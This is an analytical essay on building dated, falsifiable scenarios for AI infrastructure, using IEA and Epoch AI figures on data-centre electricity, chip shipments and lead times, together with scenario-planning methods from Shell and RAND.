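# Dated, falsifiable scenarios for AI infrastructure, and why they miss discontinuities

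## What a dated scenario is

Scenario planners prepare for an uncertain future by describing several ways events could go and working out what they would do in each. A dated scenario is a stricter version that specifies a quantity, a date up to which claims are made about it, the assumptions behind those claims, and the results that would count against them. The method is most useful where people have to spend large sums long before they can know whether they were right to. Building infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) requires this kind of spending on a very large scale.

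### What the builders build, and why they commit early

AI infrastructure is built around the accelerator, a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of such calculations. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, sits next to each accelerator and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Chip factories make both, and a separate stage called advanced packaging joins them into one component. Operators fit the components into servers, the servers into racks and the racks into a data centre, which also has to remove a lot of heat. The data centre needs power plants and a grid connection, meaning the lines, transformers and permits that let a site draw power from the public network.

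Each part of the supply chain has its own queue. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and models energy use, expected in 2026 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would last at least until the end of 2027. It also reported that gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. Transmission lines are slower still, taking three to five times as long to build as a renewable power plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). So a company that wants a large new site running in 2030 has to reserve chips, turbines and a place in the grid queue years ahead, before anyone knows what customers will be paying for then.

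According to the IEA, the largest technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion in 2025. The agency expected it to rise another 75% in 2026, which would bring it to more than $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and natural gas production. Companies can no longer fund data-centre investment from their own balance sheets alone, so the pace of building also depends on what lenders and shareholders believe about AI.

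Announced projects are a poor guide to what will exist. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned data-centre capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that the local grids can support. The IEA expects that developers will not build all of it, so someone planning a power line or a chip factory has to estimate how much they will build.

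### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and the running example

People often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, measured in gigawatts (GW) for large sites. Energy is the total it uses over a period, measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a site drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

The conversion only holds for equipment that runs at full load all the time. Tom's Hardware gives the world's data-centre capacity in late 2026 as 120 GW, with another 120 GW to come by the end of the decade. At full load, the first 120 GW would use about 1,050 TWh a year. Actual use in 2025 was 485 TWh, a little under half, though the true ratio is somewhat higher because the capacity figure is from a later date. The IEA attributes part of the gap to operators filling new data centres with servers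 gradually and often requesting a larger grid connection than they need at first. Multiplying the expected 240 GW by 8.76 would give 2,100 TWh for 2030, roughly double what the IEA expects.

The world's data centre electricity use in 2030 is a good question to practise on because the IEA repeatedly publishes estimates of it. In April 2025 its estimate was around 945 TWh, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI*. The agency's 2026 report on the same subject gave 950 TWh. Its annual World Energy Outlook gave 1,000 TWh in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable.

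The closeness of these three numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all come from the IEA revising its own work. Projections for 2030 can't be checked yet, but electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with what the IEA had projected. Another five years at that rate would take use from 485 TWh to about 1,060 TWh. The IEA's central figure of 950 TWh requires growth of only about 14% a year, so it implies a slowdown, which the agency attributes to the shortage of parts and grid connections.

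The factors behind the total change much faster than 14%. The IEA estimates that the energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Newer uses, such as generating video or running an AI agent on a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. These changes partly cancel out in the total, and a modest error in estimating either could change it substantially.

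### Forecast, projection, scenario, roadmap

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world electricity demand will grow 3.6% in 2026, with data centres among the causes. If demand grows 2%, the forecast was wrong, and the agency can't excuse the error by saying that a condition wasn't met.

A projection commits its authors to less, because it only reports what a model produces from stated conditions. The IEA's 945 TWh is an example. If the economy stalls or AI spreads more slowly than the model assumed, the number can be wrong without being much evidence against the model.

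A scenario sets out a group of conditions and describes how events unfold from them, and planners normally write several. The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which starts from a reading of governments' policies and follows where they lead. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) presents multiple scenarios and says that none is a forecast.

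A roadmap starts with a goal and sets out the steps that would reach it. The IEA's Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario is a roadmap despite its name, because it sets out how power plants and the rest of the energy system could reach a chosen goal. If the world misses the milestones, we usually learn something about the people who had to act and little about the analysis.

Writers use the four labels loosely, and the same 950 TWh could appear under any of them. The label matters because it determines what they have to concede if 2030 turns out differently.

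### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning came out of American nuclear strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, began writing accounts of the future as if written by people living in it, which he called scenarios. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points where someone has to decide. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), an attempt to automate scenario planning, still uses that definition.

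Pierre Wack, an economist, brought the idea into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Since 1965, Shell had used a planning system that covered the next six years and in effect assumed more of the same. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes what replaced it. Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French company, combined two obvious uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios did not help with any decision.

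In the next attempt, Wack's group studied each oil-producing country's interests by comparing the size of its reserves with its ability to spend the income usefully. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so none had a strong reason to pump as much as the consuming countries expected to buy. In September 1972 the group showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. The second family assumed that supply would somehow suffice, mainly to show managers how much would have to go right. The planners named one of its scenarios after the three separate miracles it required.

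The disruption came in autumn 1973, with the oil embargo. Wack's group had predicted the event but got the date wrong by about two years. Wack himself complained instead that, in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

That disappointment changed what he thought scenarios were for. He wrote that the group had at first wanted scenarios it "would not be ashamed of" when it later compared them with reality. Now it wanted to change how managers pictured the world, because managers base their decisions on that picture, whatever the planning documents contain. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise described Shell-style scenario planning as never really about predicting the future.

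### Why so many scenarios carry no test

Wack argued for giving up on prediction because forecasts work well while the world changes little, which leads people to trust them, and then fail in the years when a good forecast would be most useful. He cited five prominent forecasters whose median estimate in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

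The drawback of his answer is that nothing in the document itself can turn out wrong. Abdelwahed and colleagues list five criteria by which practitioners judge their work: a scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to conventional expectations, and the scenarios in a set should differ in structure. A workshop can check all five on the day it finishes writing, without waiting to see what happens. Even the plausibility criterion requires only that a scenario could happen, so a scenario that never happens can still have met it.

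The scoring credits the method when a war in its scenarios happens but does not penalize it when the countries stay at peace. Starting from the state of the world on 1 January 2021, their own software generated scenarios that put five of fifteen pairs of countries at war. By January 2026, three wars had broken out among those countries, and each appears at the end of a scenario.

If scenarios are meant to change minds, they should be judged by whether they change minds and decisions, and there is little evidence that they do. Much of the case for Shell's success comes from the man who ran the exercise, though he also reported its poor uptake. strategy+business observes that most companies find it hard to base decisions on the scenarios they write. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) argues that the exercise is seldom enough by itself and recommends that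 firms also monitor outside change. In AI policy, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that decision makers set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans. Both recommendations move towards scenarios that can be proved wrong.

Wack came close to writing a test. In 1973, when he considered the disruption certain and only its timing open, he named two developments that could still delay it: the discovery of new reserves on a Middle Eastern scale in a region that could absorb the revenue, or the seizure of producing countries by consuming ones. The first would have been a reasonable condition for abandoning the scenario if he had specified a size, a source and a deadline.

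### The five parts

A dated scenario has five parts. The first is a quantity that somebody already measures, in a stated unit. The second is the horizon, the last date the scenario covers. The third is the set of assumptions, and the fourth is the path, which gives values for the years before the horizon so that people can check the scenario before then. The fifth is the set of falsification conditions. These are measurable results, each with a source, a threshold and a date, that the authors agree beforehand would refute an assumption or the path.

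For the running example, a specimen might read:

> This scenario runs to 2030, when the world's data centres use 950 TWh of electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. It assumes that memory chips and grid connections stay scarce through 2027 and that investors keep financing construction. Under these assumptions, electricity use grows by about 14% a year and reaches about 635 TWh in 2027. We will withdraw the scenario if the latest IEA edition available at the end of 2028 gives a 2027 figure below 580 TWh or above 690 TWh.

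The figures for 2025 and 2030 are the IEA's, and the 2027 value assumes constant growth between them. The two thresholds are illustrative and correspond to average growth of about 9% and 19% a year. The Euronews headline *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) concerns nearly the same number as the example scenario, but no result in 2030 could contradict it because of the word "could".

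Wack would probably have disliked this example. He objected to scenarios that only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, because they gave managers nothing to judge. The objection is fair when a scenario gives only a number, which is why it must also state its assumptions. A manager can argue about whether memory chips will stay scarce, and can act on the answer. But electricity use could reach 635 TWh in 2027 with plentiful chips and few customers, and the projection would then hold even though one of its assumptions had failed. A better version would test each assumption separately.

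A harder problem remains even when a scenario is well drafted, because its writers have to express all five parts in terms they already have. They choose a quantity that some agency already counts, and they can make assumptions only about causes they have thought of. A planner writing about data-centre electricity in 2020 could easily have left out AI agents that work unattended for hours. If such a cause pushes the total past a threshold, the writers learn that they were wrong but not what they missed. And if the important change is in something nobody was counting, the total may stay between 580 and 690 TWh even though the reasoning behind that range no longer fits the industry.

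## Choosing what to measure and how far ahead to look

The example scenario above measures energy in terawatt-hours and ends in 2030. A planner has to choose the quantity and the horizon before writing any assumptions. The quantity determines who can use the scenario, and whether they can use it in time depends on the horizon.

### Five quantities

Planners can measure AI infrastructure by chips shipped, power capacity installed, electricity used, computation used to train a model (training compute), or money spent. The IEA and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publish most of the public estimates. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains how the IEA arrives at its electricity figures. Epoch AI estimates chip shipments in *AI Chip Sales* and covers the growth of training in *AI in 2030*.

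| Quantity | Who publishes it, and when | Main uncertainty | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | Epoch AI, by quarter, from company accounts | 90% ranges mostly span a factor of two | Building chip and memory factories |
| Installed power (GW) | Epoch AI, site by site, from satellite images and permits | Estimates based on cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two | Sizing grid connections and power plants |
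| Electricity used (TWh) | Spencer and colleagues at the IEA, some months after the year ends | Patchy company data | Buying fuel and setting energy policy |
| Training compute | Epoch AI, model by model | Growth of four to five times a year, a range that widens quickly | Planning AI research |
| Spending | Companies, first as budgets and then in their accounts | Changing prices | Lending and investing |

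Spending figures are available first, because companies announce budgets before they spend them. The leading data-centre companies announced $715 billion of spending for 2026. Spencer and colleagues put the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, equipment included, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so that budget would pay for 14 to 18 GW if it all went to such sites. But memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so a company can spend a lot more without getting many more machines.

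Chip counts avoid the price problem only if someone publishes them, and chip makers rarely do. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing revenue from AI products by estimated prices. Nvidia has disclosed one total that can be used to check this method, three million Blackwell chips shipped outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. Counts of delivered chips also include some that are still waiting to be installed.

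The IEA's electricity estimates are slower and depend on the chip counts. When Spencer and colleagues published their estimate for 2025 in April 2026, the four largest cloud companies had reported their electricity use only up to 2024, and the analysts had to work out Amazon's from its water use. The analysts model the world total from server shipments, so an error in counting shipments carries over into the electricity estimate.

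Terawatt-hours still suit the running example, but not an engineer choosing a transformer, who needs to know the most power a site will draw at any moment.

### Chip power and site power

In January 2026, Epoch AI published two estimates, eight days apart, of the power that the world's AI chips need. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave "over 10 GW". The second estimate, which Epoch AI compared with New York State's peak demand, was about 30 GW.

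Both estimates start from the same sales data. The first adds up the rated power of the chips, which is roughly the most they can draw for a sustained period. The second multiplies the chips' power by 2.5 to cover the servers around them, the network, cooling and power distribution equipment. The two figures agree exactly if "over 10" means 12. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the smaller figure as the power that "this hardware collectively requires". A utility that read that figure as the demand from whole sites would plan for about a third of the load.

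A third measure, IT power, falls between these two. It includes all the computing equipment but leaves out cooling and the rest of the building. In late 2026 the 99 AI data centres on Epoch AI's list had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total site power. The multiplier from IT power to total site power is 1.3 because IT power already includes the servers and network.

Capacity also has to be converted into electricity use to compare it with the IEA's figures. Thirty gigawatts running at full capacity all year would use 263 TWh. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, which reduces that to between 158 and 210 TWh. The 30 GW is also a year-end total that includes chips that ran for only part of 2025 or had not yet started, so actual use would be lower still. Spencer and colleagues expect AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030,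 more than three times as much as in 2025, which puts their 2025 figure below 155 TWh. The two organisations' estimates are therefore close.

We can now define the quantity in the running example as the electricity that all the world's data centres use in a calendar year, by the IEA's count. This includes cooling and workloads other than AI.

### Deriving the horizon from lead times

A scenario can inform a decision only if it covers years in which that decision has an effect. Spencer and colleagues give lead times of two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines. The wait for a grid connection can reach five to ten years in many places. A new chip factory, including one for memory, takes about two years to build.

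Suppose that at the end of 2026 a memory maker commits to building a factory, a second company orders a transformer, a third orders a turbine, and a fourth requests a grid connection. The factory opens at the end of 2028, the transformer arrives by the end of 2029, and the turbine arrives at the end of 2031. The grid connection comes between then and 2036. A scenario that stops at the end of 2030 covers two years of the factory's output and none of the turbine's.

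Buyers also need to know whether the equipment will pay for itself, so their scenarios have to extend past delivery into its working life. Epoch AI puts the life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. A company taking delivery in 2027 therefore needs a scenario that reaches at least 2030.

The available evidence sets an upper limit on how far ahead a scenario can usefully look. The IEA's model relies on industry projections of server shipments that run five years ahead, and its graph labels the years after 2030 "Exploration". So there is a reason to use 2030 as the horizon besides its being a round number. Unfortunately, buyers of turbines and transmission lines have to commit earliest, so they need figures for the years about which analysts have the least evidence.

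### The committed, contestable and unclaimed years

The years within the horizon fall into a committed period, when equipment that companies have already ordered largely determines what can happen, and a contestable period, when decisions not yet made can still change the result. The scenario includes no claims about what happens beyond the horizon.

In the running example, the committed period lasts until about the end of 2028. Spencer and colleagues cite analysts who estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, and a factory begun now would add nothing until a year after that. Many of the buildings are also under way. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest it tracks by planned size, to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028.

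Existing orders limit the high end of the path more firmly than the low end, because companies can cancel. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, Texas, and warns that plans can change even after construction begins. Announcements are even weaker evidence. According to SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025–2027*, developers had claimed that nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 GW would come online in 2026, but only about 200 projects totaling 10 GW now look likely. SynMax sells this kind of data, so its count needs some caution, but the gap is large enough to justify leaving bare announcements out of the committed period.

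The contestable years are 2029 and 2030, for which companies can still order memory, transformers and most of the buildings. A gas turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive too late, because the wait is around five years. The scenario gives no number after 2030, although a spreadsheet could produce one. Someone buying a turbine now therefore has to justify it on grounds other than the scenario, for example that other customers would want the electricity if the data centres didn't.

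### How growth errors compound

Two planners might agree that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, but one expects growth of 14% a year and the other 20%. After *n* years, the higher estimate is (1.20 ÷ 1.14)ⁿ times the lower one, so the ratio between them grows by about 5.3% a year.

| Year | At 14% a year | At 20% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 630 TWh | 698 TWh | 11% |
| 2030 | 934 TWh | 1,207 TWh | 29% |
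| 2035 | 1,798 TWh | 3,003 TWh | 67% |

In 2035 the gap is about 1,200 TWh, or two and a half times what all data centres used in 2025. By contrast, if the true figure for 2025 was 10% higher, both paths are too low by the same proportion in every year. Better counting therefore helps most over short horizons, while over long ones the planner's time is better spent estimating the growth rate.

The same horizon can be reasonable for one quantity and much too long for another. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts growth in training compute at four to five times a year. Over five years, compute would increase about 1,000 times at the lower rate and about 3,100 times at the higher rate, so even the stated range leaves a threefold uncertainty.

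A second calculation gives a limit on how long this trend can last. Epoch AI estimated that one leading training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, which was growing 2.3 times a year. If both trends continued, a single run would need the entire world's capacity within five to seven years. Before then, either growth in training compute would have to slow or the supply of chips would have to grow faster, and a planner extending the training trend to 2035 would have to state which of these they assume.

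### Epoch AI's lead-time argument

Lead times might also slow growth itself. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, make this argument about the computing equipment available to a leading AI company. Investors do not know how much larger AI systems will earn. Rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, they might pay for a tenfold one, wait until the resulting products are on sale, and then decide about the next. But larger expansions take longer, because the company eventually needs buildings, power plants and chip factories that do not exist yet. Investors therefore wait longer for evidence each time. Epoch AI's essay gives these estimates:

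| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

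Between $30 million and $300 billion, the lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase. The lead time in the last row is longer than the IEA's two years for a chip factory partly because Second and Ho include permits and other work before construction.

They then apply this to OpenAI, which they estimate had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. A trillion dollars is 67 times as much, and reaching it at that rate would take a little over five years, until around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect 2035.

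Adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by only about two years. The rest of the delay accumulates because each stage of growth takes longer than the one before. A rough calculation reproduces the result. If a tenfold increase adds a year, a 2.2-fold increase adds about four months, so the first such increase takes 12 months, the next 16, the next 20 and so on. Reaching a trillion dollars then takes a little over nine years from mid-2025, until late 2034.

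The growth rate of 2.2 rests on only two figures, OpenAI's spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and roughly $13 billion a year later. The essay is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but according to a caveat near the end, the true figure might be "4 months instead of 8 months". At four months, the same rough calculation puts the trillion-dollar cluster in early 2032.

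Second and Ho raise several objections to their own argument. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a large expansion in advance. The argument also concerns a company's total stock of compute, so the company could keep enlarging its biggest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share.

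Construction since then is evidence against the argument, at least for data centres. Colossus was the largest AI site Second and Ho knew of, at around 300 MW. By late 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, had 1,246 MW of IT power. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Second and Ho used Meta's Hyperion site as an example of a long lead time and expected it to be completed in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects that it will be completed in 2028.

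The evidence from spending is more mixed. Five large companies were on track to be spending more on capital projects than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so they do not appear to be waiting for returns. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the AI developer Anthropic and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Shareholders have been more hesitant. Spencer and colleagues found that growth in the market value of AI-related companies had largely stopped after October 2025, with chip manufacturers the main exception. Developers have shortened the part of the process they control, but the wait for gas turbines is five years, longer than the two to three years that Second and Ho allowed for an entire power plant.

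It is too early to reject the argument on this evidence. By the rough calculation above, OpenAI would have about $49 billion worth of compute at the end of 2026 without the delay and $44 billion with it, a difference too small to detect given the uncertainty in public estimates. By mid-2028 the figures would be about $160 billion and $100 billion, and the difference should be visible.

### Signs of a badly chosen horizon

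A horizon is too short if it ends before the equipment starts working or before the scenarios in the set diverge. Spencer and colleagues report that physical shortages have moved their high-growth case closer to their central one in the near term. Scenarios that stopped in 2027 would therefore look reassuringly similar, mostly because of orders that companies have already placed, and a turbine buyer would learn nothing from them about 2031.

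A horizon is too long if no result can count against the scenario until after the people using it have committed their money. Adding a forecast for an earlier year often fixes this. A claim about a trillion-dollar cluster in 2035 is much more useful with a figure for 2028, when the fast and slow paths should differ by more than half. Without the earlier figure, a company that ordered a turbine in 2026 because of the scenario would have been running it for about four years before anyone could show the scenario was wrong.

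## Stating the assumptions and building the scenarios

The running example now has a quantity and a horizon, but it states only two assumptions: that memory chips and grid connections will stay scarce through 2027, and that investors will keep paying for construction. Plans more often fail because of assumptions that nobody noticed, and around 1990 researchers at RAND developed a procedure for finding them.

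### Assumption-Based Planning

The US Army wanted to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, and had been doing so by extending current trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, proposed starting from an existing plan and asking what the planners had taken for granted. They treat any assertion about the future that underlies the plan as an assumption, even if it looks like a fact. One example is that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, a number that somebody had to infer from indirect measurements. Most figures about data centres are also inferred this way, so they count as assumptions too.

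The planners first look for assumptions that would force a substantial change of plan if they proved false. Dewar calls these load-bearing in a later book that reuses the title *Assumption-Based Planning*. The best places to look are statements that express a choice. Generals who stress attack over defence must believe something that makes attack the better option. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals much less, because nobody would plan to train bad ones. The researchers found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, eight of them implicit. Among the examples they printed, only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing, including the belief that American long-range weapons would be effective.

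The second step is to mark the assumptions that a plausible event could overturn before the horizon. This step needs a horizon because every assumption fails eventually. To stop experts from simply extrapolating from the news, the researchers told 16 of them to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's new purpose. The questions showed what the experts thought might have changed. Several, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, directly concerned an assumption in the doctrine.

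The next step is to choose indicators, which the RAND group calls signposts. Dewar and colleagues retell a case from Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan depended on gas prices staying high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners therefore watched for the rise of particular Soviet reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

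The last two steps produce shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar gives the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is shaping, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is hedging.

Dewar and colleagues concede that there is no good test of whether the procedure works, and instead ask whether planners find it useful. Dewar offers an anecdote about a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed a booming economy. His team pointed out the assumption, and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, and it was not ready even though the procedure had identified the right assumption.

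Applied to the memory maker from the previous section, who is deciding at the end of 2026 whether to build a factory, the steps might give this:

| Load-bearing assumption | How it could fail by 2030 | Indicator | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers keep buying more AI servers | Investors stop funding data centres | Orders for delivery in 2029 | Sell output ahead on long contracts | Choose equipment that can also make ordinary memory |
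| Each server needs more memory | Designers find ways to use less | Memory in newly announced chips | Develop new memory with chip designers | Build the factory in stages |
| Sites get power when their chips arrive | Grid connections fall further behind | Delivered chips still in storage | Press for faster connections | Agree storage and delayed delivery with buyers |

The second row, on memory, is easy to overlook because the trend has been so strong. The leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023, and Spencer and colleagues expect more than 1,000 by 2027. A utility could leave that row out, since it sells electricity, but it would need a row for cooling instead. Two users of the same scenario can therefore have different load-bearing assumptions.

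### Electricity use as a product

An easy way to find hidden assumptions in a number is to write the number as a multiplication. For data centres:

> electricity used in a year = server capacity in service × share of rated power drawn × overhead × hours in the year

Capacity in service is the previous period's capacity plus shipments, minus retirements. Rated power is the maximum a server is built to draw. Overhead covers cooling and power distribution, and engineers express it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by what its computing equipment uses. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI*, PUE is around 2 in small corporate data centres and just under 1.15 in the largest and most efficient data centres.

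Utilization understates the share of rated power a server draws, because an idle server still uses electricity. The IEA puts idle power at about 35% of the maximum for modern servers and says large operators run their machines at up to 50% utilization. If power rises linearly from idle to full load, a server at 50% utilization draws 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5, or 67.5% of its rated power.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects in its Base Case, the central scenario, that data centre electricity use will rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, while total installed capacity, including cooling, grows from about 100 GW to 225 GW. These figures imply an average load of 47% of capacity in 2024 and 48% in 2030. Almost all the projected growth therefore comes from installing more equipment, so assumed shipments are the first thing to check if the 945 TWh seems doubtful.

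### Checking the Base Case for AI servers

In their 2026 update, Spencer and colleagues project that about 20 GW of accelerated servers (servers that contain AI accelerators) will enter service each year by 2030, and that 2.2 times as many accelerators will ship in 2030 as in 2025. If capacity grows in step with the number of accelerators, shipments were about 9 GW in 2025 and rise by 17% a year, which brings the total for 2026 to 2030 to roughly 75 GW.

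At full power all year, 75 GW would use about 655 TWh. But the same analysts expect consumption at AI-focused data centres to slightly more than triple to 465 TWh, a rise of about 310 TWh. That is less than half of the theoretical maximum, so the other factors in the product have to account for the difference.

| Calculation for 2030 | TWh |
|---|---|
| 75 GW at full power all year | 655 |
| Servers shipped during 2030 run for half of it on average | 567 |
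| Overhead of 15% added | 652 |
| Servers draw 67.5% of rated power | 440 |
| Rise in consumption in the Base Case | about 310 |
| Left over, for replacing older servers | about 130 |

The leftover 130 TWh looks too high. AI-focused data centres used at most about 155 TWh in 2025, so operators would have to retire about 84% of that equipment, measured by electricity use, within five years. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips last three to six years, so many of the machines shipped in 2024 and 2025 should still be running then. The Base Case also assumes that servers will last longer than they used to.

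If lower power draw were the whole explanation and no servers were retired, the new machines would have to average 48% of their rated power. By the straight-line formula, they would then be busy only 19% of the time. The IEA reports rates that low for small, inefficient company data centres, but hardly anyone would leave AI servers idle four-fifths of the time at current prices.

A better explanation is that 75 GW is too high. The factor of 2.2 counts accelerators, and the power each one draws is rising. A server with two accelerators draws under 2 kW, or less than 1 kW each, while one with eight can draw more than 10 kW, or 1.25 kW each. If capacity per accelerator rises by half between 2025 and 2030, then shipments in 2025 were only about 6 GW, the five-year total is 66 GW, and the leftover falls to around 70 TWh, or 44% of what the old equipment used. That is a believable rate of retirement.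 Some of the new servers will also go into ordinary data centres, which the 465 TWh does not cover.

The Base Case could still be right, but it depends on assumptions about retirements and power per chip, neither of which the running example mentioned. If a shortage of new chips leads owners to keep their old servers, electricity use could exceed the forecast even if shipments match it exactly.

The memory limit of about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027 does not constrain the smooth path to 20 GW, which needs only 11 GW in 2026 and 12 GW in 2027. Building at the memory limit in both years would add 27 GW more than the smooth path and, with the loads assumed above, raise consumption in 2030 by about 180 TWh.

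Spencer and colleagues nevertheless describe the 25 GW limit as broadly in line with additions in the Base Case. Shipments may jump early and then level off, which would make the five-year total much larger than 75 GW. Or the comparison may be with total data-centre capacity, which grows by about 21 GW a year in the 2025 edition but includes cooling and ordinary servers. A planner would need the yearly figures to tell which explanation is right, and therefore whether memory is limiting electricity use at all.

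### Two axes, or every combination

Once the assumptions are explicit, the planner can vary them to build scenarios. The simplest method is to combine the extremes of the two most important uncertainties, as Wack did in his unsuccessful first attempt at Shell's French company. In the running example, the uncertainties could be growth in demand for AI (fast or slow) and the supply of chips and power (tight or ample).

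Fast demand with ample supply gives very high electricity use, and slow demand with tight supply gives very low use. The other two combinations could both end near 945 TWh, so a chart of terawatt-hours would show nearly the same line for each. But with fast demand and tight supply, memory prices stay high and a new factory does well, while with slow demand and ample supply it loses money. The grid is useful because it separates these two cases, but it leaves out everything that is not on an axis, which here includes efficiency.

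The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wanted more than two dimensions for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, so it used morphological analysis. In this method, planners list several uncertainties, combine all their possible values and remove the combinations that make no sense. CFG began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine that seemed important for policy and reasonably independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no condition, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. These nine conditions have 512 possible combinations.

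Because 512 scenarios are too many to read, the team ruled out pairs and triplets of values it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The team grouped the remaining scenarios into about ten storylines, wrote them up year by year and revised them using comments from 20 outside experts.

This method improves on two axes because planners have to delete a future deliberately, and other people can inspect the deletions. One deletion looks like a mistake. CFG defines the American lead as narrow when the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The team then ruled out combining a narrow lead with a clear front-runner and no international agreement, reasoning that a developer can't be both a year ahead and less than a year ahead. But an American developer that has fallen behind is also less than a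 year ahead. Taken literally, the deletion removes every future in which a Chinese company leads by a year and there is no international agreement.

The team made other deletions for relevance. It left out powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that nobody misuses on a large scale, and said this was not because they were unlikely. The biggest loss for infrastructure came earlier, in the cut from 25 to nine, when CFG set aside chip shortages and a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry as upstream causes, though an invasion of Taiwan does return in one of the finished stories. Leaving these out is defensible in a study of AI policy, but a memory maker that borrowed the set would be missing the uncertainties it cares about most.

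### The IEA's cases

The third method keeps one model and changes its inputs. The IEA did this in 2025 with four cases and kept all four in its 2026 update.

| Case | Change from the Base Case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 945 | about 1,200 |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, flexible supply and siting | about 1,250 | over 1,700 |
| High Efficiency | Same services from less electricity | below 945 | about 970 |
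| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment, more local delays | about 700 | about 700 |

Two of the 2030 values are approximate. The Lift-Off value is three times 2024 consumption, because Spencer and colleagues state that consumption triples, and the Headwinds value is based on the assumption that the plateau the IEA describes has begun by 2030.

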